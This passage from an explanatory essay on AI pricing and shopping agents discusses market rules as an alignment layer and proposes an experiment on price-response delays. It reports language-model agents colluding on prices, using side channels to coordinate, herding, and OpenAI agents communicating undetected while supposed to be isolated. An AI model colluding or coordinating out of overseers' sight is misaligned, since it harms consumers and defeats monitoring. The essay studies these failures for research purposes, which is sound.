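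The platform would therefore also have to choose the order of the offers. Random order removes the reward for speed, but an agent that always takes the top offer would still get the cheapest of three only a third of the time. If the platform listed the cheapest suitable offer first, the same bias would reward price cuts.

### Can a market's rules keep its agents in line?

Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) argue in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* that good behaviour depends on the market as well as the agent. Agents learn what a market's rules reward, so careful training of each agent may not be enough if the rules reward speed or manipulation. They propose describing those rules in a formal language so that designers can prove some properties in advance instead of relying on simulations. Their main examples are the continuous order book and the batch auction.

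There is good evidence that rules shape behaviour in races. Inverso and colleagues cite Gode and Sunder, who showed that even very simple traders can produce sensible market outcomes if the rules are good. The shopping agents are a newer example, because a market that delivers offers one by one rewards whoever replies first.

The argument is weaker for collusion. Inverso and colleagues list it among the possible failures but don't show which rule would prevent it. In the pricing experiments, changing the agents' instructions changed prices dramatically while the market's rules stayed the same. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the agents' average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. A regulator could hardly rely on such an instruction, since sellers have little reason to include it. Garra found that a warning in the prompt reduced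 high prices without eliminating them, while charging the agents for expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level. That supports changing incentives, but a delay doesn't make high prices less profitable the way damages do.

Sellers also control some of the features that mattered most. A platform can decide when to publish prices, but it can't easily stop a seller from keeping a full record and giving it to its agent.

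### What happens outside the market

A market's timing rules apply only to what passes through the market. If two agents can exchange messages elsewhere, they can agree on a price before either submits it, and a delay then changes only when the agreement takes effect. Fish and colleagues blocked every channel except prices, but they cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models could also communicate in other ways and did so to collude.

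Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages. In the song-choosing experiment, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* found herding among agents that could see what others had recommended. Pricing agents that share a workspace might copy one another's tactics in a similar way.

Separating agents isn't always enough. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR investigated OpenAI agents that had communicated with one another even though they were supposed to be isolated. According to Knowledge Problem's *what transactive energy already knows*, the agents coordinated undetected over about three months. METR's investigation didn't test delays. Showing agents each other's choices later might slow the spread of a tactic, but only if they had no other way to see those choices.

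### The missing experiment

To find out whether timing rules work, researchers would need to keep the agents, their prompts and the market the same, and vary three things separately:

| What to vary | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Rounds between a price cut taking effect and the earliest response | 1, 10 or 25 |
| When the agents choose prices | In the same rounds or in alternate rounds |
| What each agent sees of its rival's prices | Every price once it takes effect, a later average, or nothing |

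To lengthen the lag without hiding information, the market could keep each new price secret until it takes effect, then show it in full. The lag would also have to be the same whether the agents choose prices at the same time or in turn. Otherwise, a difference between the two settings could reflect a slower response in one of them.

If the prompts set a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of a price war should no longer sustain the monopoly price in the standard market once the lag reaches 19 rounds. Keppo and colleagues prove in a simplified model that lower collusive prices require less patience, so prices should fall at the longest lag but might not reach the competitive level. If prices don't fall at all, the threat of a price war probably wasn't keeping them high.

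Researchers should tell the agents about the delay in half the runs and leave them to discover it in the other half. If only the informed agents cut their prices, the rule works through the agents' reasoning about it, and a platform would have to make sure that sellers' agents knew about the rule. Researchers could also take a run in which prices had settled at a high level and continue it from that point both with and without the delay. They should force some price rises as well as cuts, to check whether any apparent punishment is a response to undercutting.

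The cost should be manageable with a cheap model, since all of Garra's experiments together cost roughly $100. The test for shopping agents would be even simpler. Researchers could give them the same offers one at a time or all together, vary whether the cheapest came first, second or last, and record how much the customers paid.
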